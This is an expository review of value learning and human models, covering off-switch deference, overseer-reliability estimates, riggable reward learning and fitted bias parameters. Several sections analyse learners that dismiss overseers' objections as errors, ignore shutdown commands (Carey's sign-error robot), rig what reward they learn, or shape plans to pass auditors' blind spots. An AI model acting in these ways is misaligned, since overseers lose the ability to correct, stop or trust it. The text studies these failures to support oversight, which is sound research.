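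More generally, if the learner gives the action a probability p of being good, and p is at least one half, acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p + q − 1. Deferring is better only if q, the overseer's reliability, is greater than p, the learner's confidence. A learner that is 95% sure of an action won't wait for an overseer who is right 90% of the time. That policy is correct if the 95% is accurate, but an overseer usually wants an off switch for the cases where it isn't.

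Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a robot whose belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

advantage of deferring = σ² · (responsiveness) − |μ| · (probability of being overruled)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises slightly, averaged over the robot's belief. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if it were overruled at random. The robot therefore defers only if it is uncertain and the person's decisions track what is good for them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

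A robot is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. In their simulations, making a robot less certain than its evidence warranted strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

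### How four objections can end deference

The game takes q as given, but a learner with a flexible human model estimates q from the overseer's record. It must classify each past judgment as correct or incorrect, and without an independent record of the correct answers, it can only compare the judgments with its own estimates of those answers.

Here is an invented case. The learner starts with an estimate of 0.80 for q, held about as firmly as if it had already seen the overseer get eight cases right out of ten. (Formally, this is a beta prior with parameters 8 and 2.) It has taken four actions, each of which it considers 95% likely to have been good, and the overseer now objects to them one after another. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the first objection is a mistake is

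0.95 × 0.2 / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.83

The learner therefore treats the objection mostly as evidence about the overseer, and its estimate of q falls to 0.743. After four objections the estimate is 0.596, just under the threshold of 0.6, so the learner no longer waits for permission to take the action with a 60% chance of being good.

Each update follows correctly from the assumptions, and nothing in the calculation favors the learner's own interests. If someone could prove that the four actions were bad, the same objections would raise the estimate of q to 0.857. Without such proof, the learner's estimate of the overseer's reliability depends largely on how often the overseer agrees with it. Approvals therefore raise the estimate, so an overseer who agrees with most decisions can object to some and still be rated reliable. But if the overseer protests that the four objections were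 right, the learner counts the protest as another objection.

This result assumes that the four actions were good or bad independently of each other. Suppose instead that they all came from one estimate of the person's values, with a 95% chance that the estimate was right and all four were good, and a 5% chance that it was wrong and all four were bad. Each action is still 95% likely to be good, but the result is very different.

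| Objections so far | Estimate of q, independent errors | Estimate of q, shared error | Probability that the actions were bad, shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 17% |
| 2 | 0.689 | 0.731 | 39% |
| 3 | 0.639 | 0.757 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.596 | 0.793 | 78% |

A learner that allows for an error shared across its decisions concludes that it was probably wrong all along and barely changes its estimate of the overseer's reliability, because a reliable overseer is far more likely to notice the same fault four times than to make four mistakes in a row. The shared-error assumption is also more realistic for a value learner, because a single wrong reward affects every decision based on it.

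A rigid human model with q fixed at 0.8 would still defer on the new action after any number of objections. That is an advantage, but the model would also keep deferring to an unreliable overseer. With a flexible model, an auditor should ask what evidence would lead the learner to conclude that it was wrong, rather than the overseer. The estimate of q isn't enough to determine this, since 0.596 could also come from a long record of proven mistakes by the overseer.

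### Orders that no available reward can explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a longer interaction, in which a person gives an order at every step and the robot infers the person's reward from the orders so far. The paper proves that if the person is not perfectly rational, a robot that has a correct model and acts on its best estimate of the reward does better than one that always obeys. As it learns, the robot comes to follow only the orders that are in fact best. Disobedience therefore increases over time even when everything is working, so an overseer can't treat it as a sign of failure.

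Problems arise when the robot's model of what the person cares about is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, the person cares about a set of features of each action, and the robot's model may include too few features or too many. A robot with missing features obeys less than it should, and can perform worse than one that always obeys. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeys more than it would with the correct set, but still eventually learns to perform as well as possible.

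The effect of flexibility depends on which part of the model is flexible. Extra features give the robot more ways to interpret an order as something the person wants, while extra bias parameters give it more ways to interpret the order as a mistake. For example, suppose a heating controller has low, medium and high settings, and can represent only rewards that rise or fall steadily with temperature. No such reward makes medium the best setting, so when the owner asks for medium, the controller can only treat the request as a mistake. The controller's model of values is very simple, and repeating the request would not correct it.

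Some designs are less sensitive to a wrong value of the rationality parameter, β. A robot that uses the reward under which the human's orders are most probable takes the same actions whatever β it assumes, because a wrong β only rescales its estimated reward. If the robot also uses a prior, its actions depend on β, which determines how much weight the orders get against the prior. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest considering methods that are suboptimal in theory but withstand errors in the model.

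They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten steps in their simulations. For each order, it checks whether a reward fitted to that order alone would make the order the best choice. With the right features, the check should nearly always pass, so if it often fails, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, the test increased the robot's reward when features were missing and didn't reduce it when the set was complete.

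*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a broken model can pass the test. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software represents both as the same action and always carries out the worse one. The robot predicts the person perfectly, so it passes the test, but it then does the wrong thing every time. If the better action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down.

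In Carey's main example, a single sign error is enough to cause the failure. Going ahead is worth +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and the person knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot computes +2 or +54 instead and prefers going ahead in both cases. The faulty robot also assumes that the person acts at random less than 1% of the time, and it interprets any shutdown command as one of those random acts. The −50 outcome therefore happens 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however the person plays it. Adding an off switch that the robot can ignore does not change this result.

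The theorems about deference don't cover this robot, because they assume that the robot starts with the correct set of possible rewards and the correct prior. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure as the wrong sign. Adding a shutdown routine that runs regardless of what the robot has inferred raises the expected value of the game to 0.9, but a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and for a learner with no incentive to remove or avoid it.

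*Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a learner of this kind shuts down when it should. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, which overseers will sometimes do. Another is that the learner knows what the person has observed. This may not hold when an overseer is most useful, for instance after noticing something that the learner cannot detect.

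### Low estimated rationality as an alarm

If people seem to act irrationally whatever reward the learner tries, the learner's model may be wrong. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that uses this idea. It is the main reply to the worry that a learner will dismiss its overseer's objections as errors. The robot estimates β together with the reward instead of fixing it in advance. If some reward explains what the person did, that reward gets a high β. If none does, β is low for all of them, and the robot can conclude that its model is missing something.

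The test system was a robot arm carrying a coffee cup, which people corrected by pushing it. To estimate β quickly, the robot compares the actual push, u, with the gentlest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

estimated β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the assumed penalty on effort. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down, so their push is nearly the same as the most efficient one and β is high. Someone who twists the robot's arm to keep the cup upright also moves it a little closer to the table, but very inefficiently. A robot whose model includes only distance to the table then estimates a low β.

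Twelve people took part in the user study, each correcting the robot in ways that its features could explain and in ways that they could not. When the features could explain the corrections, estimating β made no significant difference. When they could not, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the intended behavior than one with a fixed β, because it did not learn the wrong thing from corrections it couldn't interpret, though it still could not learn about the feature it lacked. Participants reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they rated the two robots similarly on completing the task and understanding what the person wanted.

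Bobu and colleagues suggest several uses for a low β. A robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask what they meant, whereas one that assists nearby could discard the correction and carry on. Stopping to ask treats the misfit as a possible fault in the robot, but discarding the correction treats the overseer's objection as human error. The user study tested a gradual form of discarding, in which the robot gives less weight to corrections it explains poorly. The results are therefore good evidence that low β detects a gap in the model, but they are not evidence that a robot would respond by giving its overseer more say.

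The robot can also fail to detect that it is missing a feature. In one trial, twelve people showed the robot how to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature it knew nothing about. Some of their paths happened to avoid a laptop, which the robot did know about, and from such a path it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often when a robot has more rewards to choose from, because one of them will usually fit a small amount of data. They also point out that the robot can't tell from a low β whether it is missing a feature or has a wrong model of human error.

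Adding parameters for specific biases probably makes a falling β an even less reliable warning. If the human model has one parameter for favoring the first option and another for haste, the system can account for an unexplained objection by raising one of those instead of lowering β, and the overseer would see nothing unusual in β. One remedy is to track how many of an overseer's objections the system attributes to error of any kind. A stricter one is to let the system lower its estimate of an overseer's reliability only when it has evidence from outside its own reward estimate, such as a measured outcome or a second overseer. That would have preserved deference in the case of the four objections, but it would also keep the system deferring to a bad overseer until it had such evidence.

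*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a more recent method in which the robot itself works out which features a person's demonstrations covered poorly, discards what it had inferred about them, and asks the person to choose between movements that differ in those features. It also explains what it is unsure about. In simulations, starting from this corrected belief beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it more.

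The robot still has to start from a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about a concern that nobody listed. Merker and colleagues also assume that after the robot gives an explanation, the person ignores every feature it didn't mention when answering, so they set the rationality parameter for those features to zero. If the robot asked only about distance to people, and the person chooses a movement because it stays away from the laptop, the robot will misread the answer.

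### Learners that can influence what they learn

The learner in the four-objection example misjudged its overseer but could not steer the verdict, as some other systems can. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study systems that act on a reward while still learning it, and define two safeguards in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. A learning process is unriggable if the learner's actions cannot change the reward it should expect to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the learned reward depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions do not affect, so that learning just means discovering those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse holds only under further conditions.

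They illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor, depending on which parent the child asks and what that parent says. Being a banker is easier and earns 10, while being a doctor earns 1.

- If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals a settled fact, and the process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the child can't favor either career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree the choice of parent decides the career.
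- If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the process is riggable, and the child picks a career by picking a parent.

A riggable learner may accept a guaranteed loss to get the answer it prefers. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either career, the child still asks her and ends up with 9, whereas asking the father would have led to 1. In a small simulated world, Armstrong and colleagues also found a learner that avoided asking either parent. Both would have said doctor, and the learner's model predicted this. But until it asked, its reward was an even mixture of the rewards for the two careers, so it went straight for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 under this mixed reward, but −0.1 under the reward that both parents would have given it. An auditor searching its records for overruled objections would find none, because neither parent had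 the chance to object.

More generally, a system that optimizes a reward while estimating it may have an incentive to favor estimates that are easier to satisfy.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the correct reward counterfactually, as the one people would have given if the system had followed some fixed default behavior. The system then gains nothing by choosing whom to ask or by not asking. In the example with two doctor answers, a learner built this way went directly to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. But the designers have to specify in advance what counts as asking and whose answer counts. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for auditing because an overseer who relabels a behavior during operation is modifying the process, and the system may be able to influence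 which labels the overseer changes.

### Whether approval still counts as independent evidence

A learner can discount an overseer's objections, but the overseer's approval can also become less informative. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI system that designs a city's transit network. Its designers test it on invented cities, and the plans look sensible and are well argued. They would trust this result more if the system had no model of people. A system that knows what people approve of may have produced a plan that looks good to them, and the only check on the plan is whether it looks good to people. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares by studying past tests, which makes the student's score a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

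As a hypothetical example, suppose half of all plans are good, and auditors approve 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. An approved plan then has an 82% chance of being good. If the system has learned what auditors overlook, and bad plans reach them in a form that they approve 80% of the time, the chance falls to 53%. That is barely above the 50% chance before the audit, even though the auditors are as careful as they were.

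A flexible human model seems worse than a rigid one here because its bias parameters identify particular mistakes to exploit, including an overseer's blind spots.

There are good replies to this argument. A model of human error harms an audit only if something selects outputs for approval, and a system could use the same model to warn auditors where their judgment is weak. If the model shows that people tend to approve whichever plan comes first, an auditor who can read this in the model can shuffle the plans. Kumar and Garrabrant say that their arguments are not decisive. They accept that avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem, because designers who keep revising a system until its output passes inspection are also selecting for approval, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker. They also accept that a system that knows nothing about people may be hard to put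 to good use.

Garrabrant later debated the question with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. The main counterargument is that people can't oversee a system's reasoning without the system learning something about them, so a ban on human models would also rule out a useful form of oversight.

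A value learner needs a human model, but its designers can control whose judgments it learns from. If the auditors did not supply the training data and the system never sees their verdicts, it has less information about what they in particular overlook. This restores only part of the audit's independence, because most people share many biases, and a system that has learned them from one group can apply them to another. Auditors can recover more of it with checks that don't rely on anyone's impression of the output, such as simulating rush hour on the proposed transit network and measuring the delays.

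## Simulations and training experiments with assumed and learned biases

In a simulation, the researcher chooses a reward and generates behavior from it, so they can check the reward a value learner infers against the true one. Experiments on real people have no known reward to check against. Chan and colleagues point out that experimenters could ask people to state their rewards, but a bias that distorts someone's choices may also distort their answer, and the experimenters would never find out. Experimenters also can't choose which biases a volunteer has. Most measurements of how much a flexible human model helps or hurts therefore come from small artificial worlds.

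### Learning how someone plans

This line of work began with a 2019 experiment in which Shah and colleagues tested whether a system could learn how people plan instead of assuming it. They generated random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that each carried a positive or negative reward. A simulated demonstrator could step in four directions or stay put, and a step sometimes went sideways instead.

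Shah and colleagues used five biased demonstrators, an unbiased one, and a noisy copy of each, for a total of twelve. The naive procrastinator heads for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way and stays there. The sophisticated procrastinator foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it. The short-sighted demonstrator considers only nearby rewards, the overconfident one underestimates the chance of slipping, and the underconfident one overestimates it.

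The planner was a neural network whose layers can approximate the steps of a standard planning calculation. Gradient descent can adjust either the network's weights or its reward input until the predicted moves match the observed ones.

Each learning method had 8,000 demonstrations. In one method, 7,000 of them came with their rewards. The researchers trained a planning network on those, froze it, and searched for the rewards behind the other 1,000. The joint method, which had no known rewards, first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent on simulated maps, then adjusted the network's weights and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. For comparison, two rigid methods trained the same network to imitate either an optimal or a noisily rational agent, then froze it.

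Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly for the reward it inferred and measuring how much true reward the plan collected, as a percentage of the maximum. The table gives their averages over all twelve demonstrators. It also gives separate averages, calculated from their individual scores, for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

| Human model | Without noise | With noise | All twelve |
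|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 87% | 47% | 67.0% |
| Assumed noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 89.5% |
| Learned jointly, from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% | 86.4% |
| Learned jointly, without that start | 3% | 3% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner for an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% | 71.9% |

Assuming optimality worked badly when the demonstrator was noisy, scoring 8.5% with the noisy version of the unbiased demonstrator and 7.0% with the noisy version of the overconfident one. The learned planners did much better on average, but their advantage came from the noisy demonstrators. Without noise, learning the planner did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. With noise, joint learning scored only about a point higher than assuming noisy rationality. Its main advantage was that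 nobody had to know beforehand whether the demonstrator was noisy. Shah and colleagues suspect that the task was forgiving, because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and knowing that is nearly enough to score well.

Using a neural network as the planner could also lower performance. With an exact planner instead, the system earned 98.1% on the optimal demonstrator, against 86% to 89% for the learned planners that had known rewards or a near-optimal start. The exact planner even beat them on all five biased demonstrators without noise, although its assumption was wrong for those demonstrators. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning biases, and they recommend a middle ground that combines learning with what psychologists know about specific biases. Their conclusion doesn't hold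 for the noisy demonstrators, on whom the exact planner did far worse.

### The assumption behind the learned reward

Joint learning earned 2.6% without the near-optimal start. The impossibility theorem implies that demonstrations alone can't distinguish the true reward from its exact opposite. The score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the inferred reward depended little on the demonstrator's behavior. A variant that alternated between training the planner and the reward earned −3.9% without the near-optimal start and 85.0% with it.

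The two joint runs used the same demonstrations and the same kind of network, but in one of them the researchers had built an assumption that people are nearly rational into the initial weights. That assumption improved the result by about 84 percentage points. Joint learning, which could depart from the assumption, scored about 19 points higher than a planner frozen at optimality. Citing the 8,000 demonstrations to an overseer as evidence for the learned values would be misleading, because the same demonstrations also led to a useless reward.

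An overseer who chose among these systems by predictive accuracy would also have missed the failure, because the system with the worthless reward predicted best. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same, and checked how often each system predicted the demonstrator's next move. Joint learning without the near-optimal start, which had learned the worthless reward, was the best predictor for all twelve demonstrators, with 62% to 73% of moves correct. With the start, it got 56% to 64%. The exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward for the optimal demonstrator but predicted only 25.7% of the moves, when guessing among five moves would get 20%. Several moves are often equally good, which makes high accuracy hard for any method.

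### Biases that reveal more than good choices

A bias can also help a value learner. Someone who always takes the better of two options reveals which one is better but not by how much. Someone who follows the softmax rule chooses the worse option less often as the difference in value grows, so the frequency of their mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems perfectly rational behavior carries no information about the reward, while the full pattern of softmax choices identifies it completely.

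One set of simulations tested whether a learner can infer more about a demonstrator's reward when the demonstrator is irrational. It used 20 random worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The learner knew the exact type and strength of the demonstrator's bias, and its error was measured by log loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the true reward). Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality, at one or more strengths, let the learner infer more than it could from a rational demonstrator. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. With 30 observed steps, a moderately optimistic demonstrator was the most informative.

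Their driving example shows why. A car has to merge between two others, and the learner must infer which of four equally likely rewards the driver has. The rewards differ in how much weight they give to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges under all four. A driver who plans three steps ahead swerves off the road to overtake if speed matters enough, and otherwise merges. The learner's log loss was 1.386 (ln 4) before it watched anyone and 1.383 after it watched the far-sighted driver, so it learned almost nothing. After it watched the short-sighted driver, its log loss was 0.690, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% on the true reward instead of 25%.

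The same short-sightedness leads to wrong inferences if the human model leaves it out. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because they never look far enough to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the small reward must be worth almost as much as the large one. Because of errors like this, the learner is on the whole less confident in the truth after watching someone than it was before, so it would have done better to keep its prior.

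Getting the type of a bias right matters more than getting its strength right. In many of the simulations, a learner that assumed the right type but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was better than assuming none. These results depend partly on a short list of candidate rewards that always included the true one. The random worlds had only three reward numbers with four possible values each, so the list contained nothing as extreme as Candidate Y. This helps explain why the results seem to conflict with the theorem that a slightly wrong discount rate rules out any useful guarantee.

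### Small errors in the human model

If nobody can write a perfect human model, it matters how quickly error in the inferred reward grows with error in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

The discouraging theorem covers continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations and any assumed human model, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is far from the one the system infers. The squared error in the inferred reward can exceed half its largest possible value.

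For example, suppose that actions are numbers between 0 and 1, the learner's model of the person treats them as about equally likely, and the person chose 0.37. Suppose also that under one particular reward, the person is a billion times likelier than the model expects to choose an action in a window one trillionth wide around 0.37. This bias changes their overall behavior by only about a tenth of a percent, but it makes the observed action overwhelming evidence for that reward. A learner whose model lacks the bias misses that evidence. Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice, since the bias has to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

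The encouraging theorem adds a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between real and assumed behavior)

The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. The divergence is Kullback-Leibler, which is zero when two sets of action probabilities match and grows as they differ more. Because the left side is a squared error, the divergence must fall to a quarter to halve the bound on the error itself.

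The bound can be very loose. Hong and colleagues show that a wrong discount rate causes a divergence of at most

2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |assumed rate − true rate| / [(1 − assumed rate) · (1 − true rate)]

This comes to 100 for five actions, rewards up to 1, a true rate of 0.90 and an assumed rate of 0.95. A divergence of 1 or 2 is large for a choice among five actions, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful here.

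Their experiments are more reassuring than this number. In three grids and a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error stayed small when the human model was nearly right. The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad, and trained a network to imitate them. The inferred reward steadily improved as the assumed human model shifted from near-optimal play towards the imitation. This is good evidence that a natural human bias doesn't behave like the adversarial one. But the unknown reward in this game was a single number, the pad's horizontal position, which left few ways for a wrong reward to fit the players' behaviour.

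Skalse and Abate object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all behavior in opposite ways, as rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for a single action do. They also object to the assumption that exactly one reward fits the data best, which fails in most real cases. Hong and colleagues openly make that assumption to study the two problems separately. They warn that relying on the linear bound when its condition fails could lead to "catastrophically bad inference without knowing it". An overseer can't check the condition just by watching the person, because it concerns how they would act under rewards they don't have.

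### A rationality parameter for each kind of feedback

A much smaller step towards flexibility keeps the softmax rule but estimates β separately for each kind of feedback. Steering a robot through a task is harder than saying which of two paths is better, so the same person may need a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated β by giving simulated people four known rewards and asking for feedback five times on each. With noisy feedback, the estimated β led to much better learned rewards than the usual default of 1 and did about as well as the true value.

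As in other grid-world tests, assuming too high a β did more harm than assuming too low a β. Suppose someone picks an option that is worse by 2 units under their true reward. The softmax rule gives this choice a probability of 27% at β = 0.5, 12% at β = 1 and 0.2% at β = 3. A learner that assumes β = 3 therefore treats one slip as strong evidence against the true reward. If the person never slips, the true reward fits as well as any other at every β, so setting β too low does little more than make the learner less confident.

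Estimating β also reduced the harm from short-sightedness and from a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, though the softmax rule describes neither bias. It didn't help with optimism. At one extreme degree of short-sightedness, the softmax rule fitted the behavior almost perfectly, but the learner still did worse than one with the correct human model because nearly every reward fitted equally well. A good fit and a stable β were therefore not evidence that the learned reward was correct.

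In a study of seven people, Ghosal and colleagues made the controls for demonstrations slippery. Estimating β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. The volunteers had to act on a reward that the researchers assigned, and assigning one is much harder for things people care about than for the colored squares used in the study.

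Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards from many paid workers' comparisons without using known answers. Their method also estimates a β for each worker, which ranges from 1 for a perfect worker, through 0 for someone who clicks at random, to −1 for an adversary. Because choices can't separate β from the size of the rewards, the method fixes the scale by convention. The paper reports that the method stays accurate with many random clickers and with adversarial workers.

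A convention about scale doesn't settle the sign, though. Because β can be negative here, another assumption, such as that most workers are honest, has to rule out the solution with every sign reversed. The model also has one reward for everybody, so a sincere worker whose tastes are the opposite of the majority's looks like an adversary. Once their β is negative, every choice they make counts as evidence for the option they rejected. An overseer could at least find such workers in the list of β values and ask them for their reasons.

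*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) sets a separate β for each feature, high for features that the robot has asked a person to attend to and low for the rest. The researchers chose the two values by testing them on simulated feedback, so the method relies on the simulated person's attention resembling a real person's.

### People who are still learning

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way across all similar tasks. This assumption fails for people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences under two models of learning.

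In the first model, the person's average loss compared with always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find the best action by predicting that the person's latest choice is best. But the observer isn't guaranteed to learn more than this. Someone who takes the same action every time may value it at 1 and all other actions at 0, or may value all actions equally. Both rewards make the behavior optimal, so no method can tell them apart.

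In the second model, the person applies the softmax rule to their current estimates of the rewards, and the estimates converge to the truth. The person still sometimes chooses worse actions, and these mistakes now let the observer infer the whole reward. The observer counts how often the person has taken each action and applies the softmax rule in reverse, as if the person had known their tastes all along.

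In an invented example with β = 1, someone chooses between A and B at random 100 times, then learns that A is worth 1.386 more and picks A 80% of the time. After 200 total choices, they have picked A 65% of the time, and the observer infers a difference of 0.62. The estimate rises to 1.21 after 1,000 choices and 1.37 after 10,000. The error from the early random choices shrinks with more data, but an auditor who looked after 200 choices would find a preference less than half its true size.

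The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it weakens when the person rarely takes some action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their results without running experiments, and they leave several of the softmax cases as conjectures. Hong and colleagues had earlier simulated a demonstrator who was still learning to land the spacecraft, and the reward error also stayed small when the demonstrator's behavior was close to the assumed model.

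### Who checks the judgment of bias

In the May 2026 method of Horter and colleagues, a language model acts as the judge of bias. If D is its estimate of the probability that a bias influenced a comparison, then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D)))

where θ sets the level of suspicion at which β starts to fall and k sets how sharply it does.

This can let a minority of labels determine which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose three labels favor the biased answer, each with β = b, and one label favors the unbiased answer, with β = u. When the two answers have equal rewards, each label pushes up the reward of the answer it favors, relative to the other, in proportion to its β. The unbiased answer therefore ends up with the higher reward only if u is more than three times b. With a fixed β, u equals b, so the answer favored by more labels always gets the higher reward.

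Consistent with this, the model trained with adjusted β values gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time on a large set of test questions about 29 cognitive biases. The same model without any of this training scored 42.4%, and versions trained with a fixed β scored below 2%. When five of every six labels were biased, the method still scored 53.5%. The improvement depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Compared with training with a fixed β, scores rose by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point on the four where it was right less than 55% of the time.

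This study used answer keys to correct the judge on the types of bias where its estimates were reversed, and to provide the validation data for setting k and θ. Even after this correction, the judge rated the correct answer as more biased in 17.8% of the validation pairs. The biased labels were simulated, so no real person could report that the judge had misread their choice.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people say. They respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This is a good defense for the Linda problem, where logic settles the answer, but a weaker one for biases like the sunk cost fallacy, which they also tested. Experiments can show that people in general persist with failing projects because of what they have already spent,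 but not whether a particular person who wants to finish one is making that mistake or keeping a promise. The model acting as judge has to decide that, and there is no known correct answer to check its decision against.

The method produces a separate β for every comparison, so an overseer could sort the comparisons by β to see which choices the system had discounted most, and the people who made them could object. Horter and colleagues measured whether the trained model gave the right answers, not whether anyone could use such a list to find the judge's mistakes. The other experiments have the same limit, because they score a reward against a truth that an overseer wouldn't have. In Shah and colleagues' grids, a score of 86% could come from one absurd reward that would be obvious on the map, or from small errors on many squares that nobody would notice.

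## Bias models fitted to real people's choices

Psychologists and economists have fitted bias parameters to real people's choices for decades. Like overseers, they have had to judge the fitted values without knowing the true ones.

Much of the experience with fitting bias models comes from prospect theory, a model of how people choose between gambles. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992 as cumulative prospect theory. In a common version, a gain of x dollars has the value x^α and a loss of x dollars has the value −λ · x^κ. If the exponents α and κ are below 1, each further dollar counts for less than the one before (curvature). If λ is above 1, losses weigh more than equal gains (loss aversion). A separate weighting function can represent people treating a 1% chance as if it were larger. The model does not define any of these parameters as a mistake.

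### Recovering known parameters

Parameter recovery is the standard check on whether an experiment can measure a parameter. The researcher picks parameter values, simulates the choices a person with those values would make in the planned experiment, fits the model to the simulated choices, and compares the fitted values with the original ones. If they differ greatly, the experiment can't measure the parameter even in people who follow the theory perfectly. A close match is weaker evidence, because real people may not follow the theory used to simulate the choices.

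Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, ran such a study and found that prospect theory can produce loss aversion without λ, through the curvature of the value function, unless the researcher constrains the other parameters. For example, if someone's exponents are α = 0.7 for gains and κ = 0.9 for losses, and λ = 1, then losing $100 has a value of −63.1 and winning $100 has a value of 25.1. The loss weighs 2.51 times as much as the gain, even though λ = 1 on its own would indicate no loss aversion. Someone else might have exponents of 0.7 for both and λ = 2.51. The table shows how much each person would need to be able to win to accept a coin toss, if they weight the two sides of the coin equally.

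| Amount at risk | Gain needed with unequal curvature and λ = 1 | Gain needed with equal curvature and λ = 2.51 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $153 | $186 |
| $100 | $373 | $373 |
| $200 | $909 | $745 |

These people can hardly be distinguished in an experiment unless its stakes range well beyond $100. The difference matters if an assistant treats loss aversion as a bias and curvature as a taste. Such an assistant would "correct" the second person by setting λ to 1, and would then accept on their behalf any coin toss that offered more than $100 against a loss of $100. It would leave the first person's demand for $373 unchanged.

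Even the meaning of λ depends on the other parameters. If the researcher records the first person's money in cents instead of dollars, the same preferences require λ = 0.40, and an overseer who read only that number would think losses hardly bothered that person. Setting the two exponents equal removes this problem. But if someone's sensitivity to large losses differs from their sensitivity to large gains, the fitted λ will also reflect that difference.

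Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne, in *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, argue that strongly correlated parameters are harder to estimate and interpret, and that these correlations are especially likely in models that combine a subjective value function with a probabilistic choice rule. Most value learners have this structure. If subjective value is the dollar amount raised to the power α, the values of $100 and $50 differ by 2.93 when α = 0.5 and by 29.3 when α = 0.9. A person with α = 0.5 and a rationality parameter of 1 therefore chooses between those amounts with the same probabilities as a person with α = 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 0.1. An overseer who treats low estimated rationality as a warning sign should first check whether it merely offsets the estimated curvature of the value function.

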